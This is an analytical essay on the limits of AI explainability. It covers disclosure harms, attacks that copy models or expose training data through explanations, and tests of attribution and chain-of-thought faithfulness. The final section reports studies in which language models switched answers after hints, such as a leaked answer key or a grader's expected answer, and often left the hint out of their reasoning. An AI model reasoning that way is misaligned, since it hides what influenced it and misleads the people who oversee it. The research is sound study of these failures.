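A hiring rule with a single input shows that a complete explanation of a decision may not help someone judge whether it was fair. One company's data showed that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one that came with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. If an employer rejected an applicant for using the preinstalled browser and told them so, the explanation would be true and complete. But the applicant still wouldn't know whether the choice of browser reflects diligence, age, income or chance, and so couldn't judge whether the rejection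 was fair.

The philosopher John Zerilli notes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI treats explanation as a way to assess whether a decision is justified. People make that assessment by comparing the rule behind the decision with what they already believe about the world. When the rule is strange, they cannot use those beliefs to judge whether it is justified, however fully it is described.

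Explaining a model exposes rules that are plainly wrong, but people cannot always judge the less obvious ones. Selbst and Barocas cite a model for pneumonia patients that associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the data did survive more often, but only because they came to hospital sooner and received more intensive care. Anyone with a little medical knowledge could see that the rule was dangerous. If the model had relied on a history of skin cancer instead, a doctor would not have known whether to trust it. Intuition can also mislead people, who easily invent plausible explanations for false patterns and dismiss true patterns that surprise them.

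Selbst and Barocas therefore want a further kind of disclosure, in which developers document why they built the model as they did, including what they chose to predict, which data they used, and which alternatives they rejected. Someone inspecting a finished lending model, for example, may not be able to tell whether it was trained to predict profit or missed repayments. The documents would help less with the browser rule if they recorded only that the variable predicted well, although they might show whether anyone had checked its effect on older applicants.

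### Who has to do the checking

Even a clear and sensible explanation helps only people who have time to use it. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, feared that the search for a legal right to an explanation would encourage a "transparency fallacy", which their follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2017), describes as an illusion of remedy. People who are harmed must use the explanation to seek a remedy on their own, and most lack both the time and the expertise, so the right can leave most harm uncorrected.

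Kroll and colleagues point out that individual complaints miss both discrimination that no single case can reveal and errors in people's own favour, which they do not report. A bank could quietly waive its rules for friends of the manager without receiving a complaint. Selbst and Barocas object on moral grounds to explanations that tell people how to get a better result next time, because these take the rule for granted and shift responsibility for bad outcomes from the designers to the people affected.

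Edwards and Veale propose alternatives that rely less on individual users, including impact assessments before a system's release, certification, court review, and agencies that act on users' behalf. Edwards and Veale would still keep individual rights alongside these measures, which seems right because agencies need complaints to know what to investigate.

An agency is one example of a critical audience, which Kemper and Kolkman (2019) describe in *Transparent to whom?* as people with the skill and the will to question a model. They argue that no algorithm is accountable without such an audience, and that publication does not create one. Their evidence comes partly from a study of eight models in government and the analytics industry. The British government had released its 2050 Calculator, a model of energy use and emissions, for anyone to examine. The developers noticed that very few people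 read the documentation. They also felt that people had become less inclined to contest the results, apparently because openness made the model seem trustworthy.

This is the developers' impression rather than a count of challenges, and the quality of the model may explain why people objected less. But if the impression is correct, openness can reduce the scrutiny that is supposed to justify openness.

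Expert reviewers may not question assumptions they share with a model's developers. The United States Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British government model for simulating pensions. The Office used the same type of model itself, which qualified it to review Pensim2 but also made it unlikely to question the choice of that type. Even developers may not fully understand their own model. One Pensim2 developer reported having "no idea" how colleagues had originally derived some of the parameters.

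### Transparency as a precondition

Many defenders of transparency accept most of this. In a blog post about the project that became IEEE 7001, Winfield wrote that transparency "on its own is not enough" and that trust also requires accountability. He argued that people need transparency to find out who is responsible when a system fails. The critics mostly show that disclosure is not sufficient for a remedy, but it may still be necessary. Without Cedar's records, neither an agency nor a critical audience would have anything to examine.

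Disclosure is not necessary for every purpose, however. Kroll and colleagues mention a study in which testers posing as car buyers all bargained in the same way, but dealers offered women and members of minorities worse prices than white men. The researchers found this discrimination without any disclosure by the dealers, but a test of this kind cannot establish why it happened or who decided on it. Winfield's point applies to those questions.

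In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop explaining black boxes and build models simple enough to read. A post hoc explanation that matched the black box in every case would amount to the same model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also held that a carefully built simple model is often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of previous convictions. If so, it is hard to justify Alder's several million parameters when Cedar uses three inputs.

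Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, share her preference and call post hoc explanation "fool's gold", but they expect a real loss of accuracy in some cases, including in medicine. They would rather policymakers faced that trade-off openly. The proposal also applies to fewer systems than its logic suggests, since nobody has a scorecard that can replace a conversational system or a general image-recognition system.

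Where a readable model can be used, it removes inscrutability, but its rules may still seem strange. Selbst and Barocas point out that Rudin and her co-authors used only features with an obvious connection to crime in their work on predicting reoffending. A three-line rule based on web browsers would be just as simple but still puzzling. A readable model also may not reach an audience, as with Cedar's scorecard while it stayed in the analysts' office. Amsterdam's attempt to use a readable model for welfare applications is a practical test of the idea.

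### Whether people meet the same standard

Zerilli and three colleagues argued in 2019 that many critics hold AI to a standard that human decision-makers do not meet. A loan officer cannot describe how their own brain works, and people's accounts of their motives are often unreliable. People who ask why a loan was refused accept an ordinary reason, such as high debts. On this view, it is therefore unreasonable to demand a full account of how a machine works.

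The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument about medicine in the same year. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods, but evidence of benefit justified prescribing both drugs. London would apply the same standard to a diagnostic system, putting careful testing for a specific task ahead of an explanation of how the system works.

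Birch Bank's letter gives the applicant about as much as they can fairly expect if the charge of a double standard is correct and the reason in the letter is true. But people and machines differ in ways that matter here. A loan officer can answer a follow-up question, and a prejudiced one affects the customers of one branch, while a flawed model affects every applicant in the country. Kroll and colleagues also give a reason to expect more of software. An organisation can fix a computer's rule in advance and prove afterwards that the computer followed it, which nobody can do with a human mind. It may therefore be fair to hold software to a higher standard where that standard is easier for it to meet.

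London's comparison is most convincing where somebody measures the results, as a hospital can by following its patients to find out which diagnoses were wrong. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it cannot defend those refusals by their results alone, and the applicants have a greater need to know its reasons.

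## When full disclosure causes harm: formal models and demonstrated leaks

Ananny and Crawford listed harm among the limits of transparency but did not work out when it occurs. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) collected cases from economics and game theory in which true information leaves people worse off. It also warned that companies might use empty explanations to soothe their customers. Mathematicians and computer scientists have since worked out the conditions for several of these harms, and in some cases have found that secrecy does more damage than disclosure.

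### A shortcut that slows everyone down

Weller takes one example from the mathematician Frank Kelly, who published it in 1991. Six cars have to get from a start to a finish through either junction U or junction V. The delay on each road depends on x, the number of cars using it.

| Road | Delay with x cars |
|---|---|
| Start to U | 10x |
| U to finish | x + 50 |
| Start to V | x + 50 |
| V to finish | 10x |
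| U to V (connecting road) | x + 10 |

While nobody knows about the connecting road, three cars take each route. Each car spends 10 × 3 = 30 units of time on one road and 50 + 3 = 53 on the other, or 83 in total. A driver who switched would be the fourth car on the new route and would need 40 + 54 = 94.

Now all six drivers learn of the connecting road. A driver on the route through U who turns off towards V takes 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 and saves 2 units. But this adds a fourth car to the road from V to the finish, which costs each of the three drivers already using it 10 units. Their trip now takes 93, and one of them can cut it to 92 by taking the connecting road as well. The traffic then settles with two cars on each of three routes:

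- Through U only: (10 × 4) + (2 + 50) = 92
- Through V only: (2 + 50) + (10 × 4) = 92
- Through U and then V: (10 × 4) + (2 + 10) + (10 × 4) = 92

No driver can now save time by switching alone, and all six are 9 units slower than when they knew less.

In Kelly's other version, the drivers know about the connecting road, but there is an even chance that roadworks add 30 units to it. If they can't find out, they expect a delay of x + 25 on that road. The first driver to try it would expect a trip of 30 + 26 + 40 = 96, so everyone stays on the old routes, which take 83. If a traffic service tells all of them whether there are roadworks, they avoid the road on days with roadworks (83) and crowd onto it on other days (92). The average trip is then (83 + 92) ÷ 2 = 87.5, so the accurate report adds an average of 4.5 units to each driver's trip.

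The result depends mainly on the assumption that each driver's choice delays the others, an effect economists call an externality. If the delays stayed at 30, 53 and 10 regardless of traffic, drivers who learned of the connecting road would take 30 + 10 + 30 = 70 rather than 83, and nobody would lose. The example also assumes that drivers care only about their own time and pay nothing for the delay they cause. A toll worth 3 units would bring the first driver's total on the connecting road to 81 + 3 = 84, more than the 83 without it, so the driver would stay off the road and the information would do no harm.

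The possible damage is also limited. In 2002, Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that if delays increase linearly with traffic and each driver is a tiny part of the flow, selfish drivers take at most a third longer on average than under the best possible plan. In Kelly's network, they take about 11% longer.

Weller's other example, about fairness, is Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod's simulation of four tribes whose members could cooperate with one another or refuse to. Each member could see which tribe the others belonged to. Over time, almost all of them came to cooperate only with their own tribe. They could not have discriminated this way if tribe had been invisible, although in real life people can often guess such a trait from other information.

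The two examples apply only by analogy to disclosing how an AI system works. A closer case might be a hospital network that publishes its predicted waiting times, causing every patient to head for the same clinic.

### Gaming a published threshold

Suppose an applicant has a measure x, gains b by reaching a published threshold t, and loses c for each point they add to x. Reaching the threshold is worthwhile if c(t − x) ≤ b, or equivalently if x ≥ t − b/c. So everyone within b/c below the threshold raises their measure to t, and people further below leave theirs unchanged.

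Cedar Bank lends to applicants with at least 60 points. If a loan is worth £600 to an applicant and each point costs £40 to gain, the ratio of benefit to cost, b/c, is 15, so everyone with 45 to 59 points moves up to 60.

Whether this is harmful depends on how they do it. Imagine that Cedar's scorecard gave points for holding several credit cards. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) uses this as an example of something unrelated to repayment. Someone who moves from 45 to 60 by opening new cards is as risky as before, but Cedar can no longer distinguish them from someone who already had 60 points, so it makes more bad loans. It could raise the threshold to 75, which only people who started with at least 60 can afford to reach. Cedar would then lend to the right people again, but a sound borrower who started at 60 would have to spend £600, the full value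 of the loan, on cards they don't need.

If applicants pay off debt instead, the same movement helps the bank. On Cedar's real scorecard, clearing £5,000 of debt adds 10 points, and people with less debt are generally more likely to repay. Cedar would then want applicants to know the rule.

People can raise their scores on many measures either by improving or by gaming the measure. A student can get a better exam mark by studying or by cheating, so the effect of publishing the pass mark depends on which is easier. Publication does the most damage when the measure is only a signal of quality and is very easy to change. In an example from Selbst and Barocas, an employer prefers applicants who have installed a new web browser. If the employer announced this, everyone would install one and the employer would learn nothing from it.

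### What secrecy costs

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, measured how transparency affects an algorithm's designer by dividing the designer's losses when users know the algorithm and respond to it by the designer's losses when the algorithm is secret. In their comparison, users can respond only when the algorithm is transparent.

Ghalme and colleagues dropped that assumption. People who don't know a rule try to work it out from what happened to their friends or from advice online. In Germany, a campaign collected volunteers' data to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, a secret credit score. Ghalme and colleagues therefore compared a published rule with a secret one that applicants guess at and then try to satisfy. They call the increase in the decision maker's error rate under secrecy the "price of opacity".

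A small error in the guess can have large effects. Suppose Cedar has raised its threshold to 75 to allow for gaming but keeps the number secret, and applicants believe it is 74. Those who started between 60 and 73 pay to reach 74, while those already at 74 do nothing. Cedar refuses all of them, although they are the sound borrowers it wanted and each would have reached 75 if they had known the number. If applicants believe the threshold is 76, the harm is much smaller. Only those who started at exactly 60 give up, because 16 points would cost them £640.

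Ghalme and colleagues proved that secrecy is certain to increase errors if the share of applicants whose outcome it changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate. Suppose the published rule misjudges 5% of applicants and secrecy changes the outcome for 12%. Secrecy can correct at most the 5% who were misjudged, so at least 7% must go from a right decision to a wrong one, and the error rate rises by at least 2 percentage points.

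They also tested the idea on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American lending site. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few other people's results, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. With few results to learn from, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants missed out on a loan they would have got under a published rule. One user would have been approved without changing anything, but nearly all of that user's contacts on the site had been refused. The user misjudged the rule from those refusals, changed their details and was refused too. Secrecy therefore did most harm to people with few or unrepresentative contacts.

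The researchers simulated how applicants would respond and used the site's own risk scores, rather than repayment records, to decide who was creditworthy. They also found cases where secrecy reduced errors because the applicants' wrong guesses happened to cancel out mistakes in the rule. Even so, according to *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), they were the first to show that a decision maker can make fewer errors by releasing its rule to people who will game it.

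Openness can be beneficial even when gaming makes a signal worthless. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a model of hiring. The following numbers are invented but fit the model's assumptions. An employer has 100 applicants, half of them talented, and the job is worth 10 to whoever gets it. A degree makes people more productive and costs talented applicants 6 and the others 11. Glasses have no effect on productivity, but 80% of the talented applicants and 20% of the others wear them, and anyone can get a pair for almost nothing.

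If the employer secretly selects people with glasses, applicants can't guess which of many possible traits matters. Without a degree, a talented applicant has an 80% chance of a job worth 10, or 8 on average. A degree costs them 6, so getting one would leave them with at most 4, and nobody gets one. If the employer publishes the rule, everyone buys glasses and the employer can no longer learn anything from them. Talented applicants then need a degree to stand out, which is worth the cost for them, while the others would lose 1 by getting one.

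| | Secret rule | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Talented applicants hired | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Other applicants hired | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Average gain for a talented applicant | 8 | 4 |
| Average gain for another applicant | 2 | 0 |

The employer gets every talented applicant, all with degrees, while both groups of applicants are worse off. Wang and colleagues found that in most cases where the employer prefers openness, applicants prefer secrecy, and vice versa. Both sides can gain when a degree costs a moderate amount and only slightly more for the less talented, because then everyone gets one and is hired.

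The employer gains from publishing its rule only if it has a better source of information than glasses. If it had only a signal that applicants could easily fake, publishing the rule would leave it choosing at random. The model also reduces hiring to two yes-or-no traits at a fixed wage, so it can't show whether a particular employer should publish its rule, but it does undermine the claim that gaming is always a reason for secrecy.

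### Copying a model from its explanations

An organisation that keeps its model secret may still reveal it through the explanations it gives. Many explanation methods start from the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each input rises. For a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, each of these rates is the input's weight, so the gradient is the complete list of weights.

Cedar's scorecard is linear apart from its starting 50 points. Suppose Cedar keeps it secret but sends the applicant who scored 53 a letter explaining how much income, debt and missed payments each change the score. The applicant can then calculate the starting figure (53 − 30 + 12 + 15 = 50), so one letter reveals the whole scorecard. A rival who saw only scores would need those of at least four different applicants to work out the starting figure and the three weights.

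*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this to neural networks. A common type of small network behaves like a linear model within each of many regions, so the gradient stays the same until the input crosses into another region. The difference between the gradients on either side gives the weights of one unit, apart from a plus or minus sign that a later step determines. Someone copying the model can search for these crossings and recover the units one at a time.

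In one experiment, a copy of a network that recognises handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the network's ordinary output. For two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries needed by a factor of about ten. When the copy used one of these two designs and the original used the other, gradients still gave a tenfold reduction in one case but helped very little when the designs were swapped.

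A counterfactual explanation, which states what change would have altered the decision, reveals where the threshold is. Cedar could tell the same applicant that £3,500 less debt would have added the missing seven points. In 2024, *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* noted that few researchers had studied using such explanations to copy a model. In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on copying models. One team had made exact copies of decision trees (models built from a series of yes-or-no questions) using only counterfactual explanations, often with far fewer queries than an earlier method needed. Limiting queries therefore gives weak protection, especially since a copier can spread them over several accounts.

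Simple models are generally the easiest to copy, so the readable models that Rudin recommends are also hard to keep secret. A company whose model is copied may lose a trade secret, and applicants with a copy can practise gaming the model in private. But a public agency with no competitors has less to lose, and outside researchers could use a copy to look for discrimination.

### Revealing who was in the training data

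Explanations can also expose the people whose records an organisation used to train its model. Suppose an insurer has someone's medical details and wants to know whether a hospital trained a model on them. If the hospital used only cancer patients' records, finding out that this person's record was included would reveal their diagnosis.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, showed that the size of the numbers in an explanation can reveal whether a person's data was used to train the model. In some explanations, these numbers are slopes, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Models are often more certain about cases from their training data than about new ones, and when a model is certain, the slopes are small. In logistic regression, for example, each slope is a weight multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted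 probability. At a probability of 99%, the multiplier is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. At 60% it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, about 24 times as large. An attacker who sees unusually small slopes can therefore guess that the person was in the training data.

Shokri and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell which records came from a model's training data. Half of them did, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack beat guessing on shopping records with 600 features and Texas hospital records with 6,170, but not on census records or another set of hospital records, both with far fewer features.

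The attack depends mainly on overfitting, which means that a model fits its training examples much better than new ones. The shopping model was right about every training example but only 75% of new ones. The census model scored 85% on both, so its training examples did not stand out. But overfitting was not enough by itself. The attack also failed on image models that overfitted badly, because their gradients varied so much from one picture to the next.

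Shokri and colleagues found no extra leakage from explanations when the attacker already knows how far the model's output was from the correct answer. Withholding explanations would therefore do little to protect people from such an attacker. Explanations are more dangerous when a service otherwise reveals only its decision.

Some explanations leak data more directly because they show the training examples that most influenced a decision. With enough queries, Shokri and colleagues could recover almost all the training data in some cases. Members of minorities were at particular risk because unusual records tend to have more influence.

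More recent attacks also work on image models. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on such models and extracted up to 74.9% more information about who was in the training data than earlier work had reported. Adding noise to the explanations, capping extreme values and hiding some of the numbers cut the leakage by between 46.5% and 95%, and reduced the explanations' usefulness by less than 3.3% on average. If the result holds for other kinds of data, an organisation can prevent much of this leakage without giving up explanations.

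Protection against one attack may not work against another. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study in which altering the explanations reduced the accuracy of a copied model by less than one percentage point. They conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. They also found many studies that changed several parts of an attack at once, which makes it hard to tell how much of the leak came from the explanation. The evidence is mostly about tables and images, with little about language models.

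An explanation can also reveal details about the person who receives it, even if they were never in the training data. If Cedar writes in its letter that an applicant lost 12 points because of debt, any reader who knows the scorecard can work out that the applicant owes £6,000. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, researchers reconstructed customers' private details from explanation reports produced by Google, Microsoft and IBM services. A bank should therefore protect such a letter as carefully as the application. It can also give sensitive details only to people it already trusts, as Weller recommends, rather than publishing them to earn trust.

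### When attackers can act first

Disclosing a weakness helps attackers as well as the people at risk, so the outcome depends on who can act sooner. If attackers need two days to build a working attack and website owners need ten days to install a fix, the sites are exposed for eight days. For this reason, security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the program's makers and publish the details once a fix is ready.

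On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). Details had leaked early, and the security firm OffSeq's decoy servers received a suspicious request about 16 hours before the fixes (OffSeq, *PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026). Amazon traced attempts back to 17 October, before the news broke (Greig, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, 2026). Attempts soon reached the millions, but most of the published attack methods worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). Three days later, Greig described at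 least six successful attacks and an alleged campaign against servers linked to the American government (*Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, 2026).

The case supports the usual practice only in part. Secrecy did not prevent the earliest attempts, and once attackers know about a flaw, continued silence leaves website owners exposed without warning. Those owners could install a fix, but a company that publishes a model's parameters cannot recall downloaded copies, so if someone later finds a dangerous weakness, a corrected version won't reach everyone.

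### How often the harm occurs

A formal model can prove that a harm is possible and identify the conditions for it. Kelly's six-car example refutes the claim that more true information always helps, but it can't show how many cities have such a road. To estimate how often a published threshold does harm, a regulator would need to know how many applicants are within b/c of it, what they do to reach it, and whether that changes their real risk.

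The leak experiments go further because the researchers extracted the information. However, Milli and colleagues and Shokri and colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves. Researchers are also more likely to publish an attack that works than one that fails, so the share of successful attacks in the literature probably overstates the risk to a typical system. Estimating that risk would require testing systems in use, with the explanations their users receive.

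## Tests of whether explanations match what the model does

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes the process that produced the output. Birch Bank told a refused applicant that their debts were high for their income. That explanation is faithful if the debts raised the model's estimate of risk, but not if the model was responding to the applicant's postcode instead. Asking people whether an explanation is convincing doesn't measure its faithfulness, because a false reason can be just as convincing as a true one. Researchers instead change the inputs, the model or the explanation, and check whether everything else changes as it should.

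### Two identical inputs

Feature attribution, a widely used kind of post hoc explanation, gives each input a share of the credit for an output. Many methods calculate the shares with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. These methods treat the inputs as the players. They reveal the inputs one at a time, record how much the expected output changes at each step, and average each input's changes over every possible order. The popular software package SHAP works this way.

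Suppose a model receives an applicant's income twice, once from the application form and once from the tax office, and the two figures always agree. Both are in thousands of pounds above or below the average, so each averages zero. The model returns the first figure and ignores the second: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For an applicant who earns £4,000 more than average, both inputs are 4 and the output is 4.

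The calculation needs an expected output whenever one or both inputs are still hidden, and there are two standard ways to get it. The marginal method fills in a hidden input with values from the whole population, regardless of the other input. The conditional method uses only values from people who match the input already revealed.

| Inputs revealed | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
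|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 4 | 4 |
| Second only | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

With the marginal method, revealing the first input raises the expected output from 0 to 4 in either order, and revealing the second changes nothing, so the first gets a credit of 4 and the second gets 0. With the conditional method, whichever input is revealed first gets 4, because either one is enough to determine the output, and the other gets 0. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets (4 + 0) ÷ 2 = 2.

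*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a similar example to argue that only the marginal answer is right. Changing the second input alone never alters the output, so that input should get no credit. However, the marginal method runs the model on combinations of inputs that no real person could have, such as 4 on the form and −3 on the tax record. That is harmless here, but a more complicated model may behave arbitrarily on combinations absent from its training data.

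The conditional method avoids impossible people, but its results depend on which inputs the analyst lists. If the analyst leaves out the tax figure, the credit for the first input rises from 2 to 4, even though the model hasn't changed. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a "catch-22" and note that if one of two matching inputs is a sensitive characteristic, two fairness audits of the same model could report different numbers for that characteristic.

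The two methods answer different questions, so neither is simply wrong. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed this with two experiments in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* In the first, they trained a simple model on loans from the American site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's inputs by how much each method credited them for the prediction, and replaced the inputs one by one with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking, so the marginal method is more useful to a borrower who wants to know what to change.

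The second experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking found more of the 40. A model can rely on one gene from a group whose activity rises and falls together, while a biologist wants to know about the whole group. The conditional method can also reveal that a model relies on a stand-in for a variable its makers left out. When Chen and colleagues explained a mortality model, body mass index received credit even though the model did not use it, because it was correlated with inputs the model did use.

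A borrower and a fairness auditor may therefore reasonably want different credits for the same decision. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey many such methods and conclude that all of them make assumptions. They want researchers to publish those assumptions alongside the credits.

### Sanity checks

In 2018, researchers commonly explained an image model's output with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. They often judged these maps by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that do not depend on how a map looks.

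1. Replace the network's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the learning should change.
2. Shuffle the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe may carry the label "shirt", and train a new network to memorise them. A map that reflects the real connection between images and labels should differ between the old and new networks.

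The two methods that passed were the plain gradient, computed pixel by pixel, and GradCAM, which highlights broader regions. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that produces sharper pictures, failed. Its maps barely changed when the parameters were randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. A neat outline of a bird could therefore convince a viewer that the network had recognised the bird, even though the method would draw nearly the same outline for an untrained network.

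*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) complicated this result with tests on pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the right object and passed, as did the plain gradient. So the outcome of a sanity check depends partly on the images. A failure is a good reason to distrust a method for a similar task, but a pass shows only that the map depends on the model in some way.

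### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are complete and linear, two properties their designers had considered strengths. A method is complete if the credits it gives the inputs add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of reference cases. It is linear if, whenever a model adds together a separate function of each input, each input's credit depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

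A model whose only input is income illustrates the cause of the problem. Completeness requires the credit for income to equal the model's output minus its average output. If an applicant's predicted risk and the average are both 8%, income gets zero credit, whether a pay rise would lower the applicant's predicted risk, raise it or leave it unchanged. This is because the credit compares the applicant with the average and does not measure the effect of a small change in income. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs.

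The theorem states that for any two ways a model might behave near a case, such as risk rising or falling with income, there are models of both kinds with identical credits. Someone who has only the credits therefore can't be sure of doing better than a coin toss at telling them apart. This affects the common practices of using attribution to advise people what to change and to check whether a model relies on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

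The theorem needs two assumptions. The input must be able to vary around the applicant's value, with some reference cases outside the range under study. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, which is why borrowers could still use the marginal credits as a guide in the LendingClub experiment. This difference gives some support to Rudin's preference for readable models.

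The theorem covers the worst case, so real networks might not have the awkward shapes it depends on. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

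The theorem does not rule out a more laborious approach, running the model many times with altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the inputs do, and an inspector wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. With one input, n random trials have a 1 − 0.6ⁿ chance of detecting such an effect, or about 92% after five trials. For ten inputs that vary together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance requires roughly 20,000 runs. That is feasible for a credit model, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The inspector also has to decide in advance exactly what to look for.

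### Newer results on attribution

Later work has found failures in simpler settings. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which the only input that matters gets a SHAP score of zero. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that scores for whole groups can succeed.

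*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. Suppose two equally accurate credit models are trained on the same data, but one relies more on income and the other relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A ranking has to change between the models to be right about both. If it stays the same, it is either wrong about one of them or declares a tie, which leaves the two inputs unranked.

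Rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the credits over at least 25 retrained models cut reversals to below 1%, mostly by reporting ties. The average is more useful to a researcher who studies lending in general than to a refused applicant, who needs an explanation of the particular model that refused them.

### Reasoning that a model writes out

Attribution is poorly suited to language models. Liao and Vaughan (2023) point out in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* that the same prompt can produce different answers, providers may update a model without giving details, and no technique fully explains the reasoning behind an output. Attribution scores for thousands of separate words would also explain little.

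Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a series of steps before the final answer. It reads like a record of how the model reached the answer, but nothing in the way these models work guarantees that it is one. One warning sign, described in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. For instance, it might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter.

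Other tests intervene more directly. One kind cuts steps from the written reasoning or inserts mistakes to see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same however badly the steps are corrupted, it probably did not depend on them. Another kind alters the model's parameters to remove the knowledge behind one step. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares the two kinds and finds them "related but asymmetric", so a model that improves on one will not necessarily improve equally on the other.

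A third approach is to add a hint to the question. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved disclosure only modestly before the gains levelled off.

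Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases. A separate language model judged that the reasoning disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended heavily on the kind of hint but little on the size of the model.

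| Hint | Disclosed when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, left no wording for a judge to look for.

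These figures do not show that models became more faithful after 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, and Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a looser standard for disclosure and possible changes to the model. The rates also depend on the judge. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and then used three other language models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, it gave 98.9% where the first judge gave 68.3%, and there was no set of human-labelled cases to check which was more accurate. None of the 12 models was among the strongest available by late 2026.

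The gap between how often the reasoning and the final answers mention the hint is large enough to matter despite this uncertainty. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, according to a keyword count, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its final answers. If a bank used such a model and a manager's note influenced it to refuse an application, the applicant would probably learn about the note only by seeing the full reasoning.

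A hint test can prove that an explanation left something out but not that it is complete, because reasoning that mentions the planted hint may still omit other influences. *Position* (2026) describes a broader test, which changes the factors presented as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. It also proposes training models to pass such tests. This could make written reasoning more faithful, but a model might also learn to do well on the test without improving elsewhere, especially since existing measures of faithfulness only partly agree.

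### Inside the network

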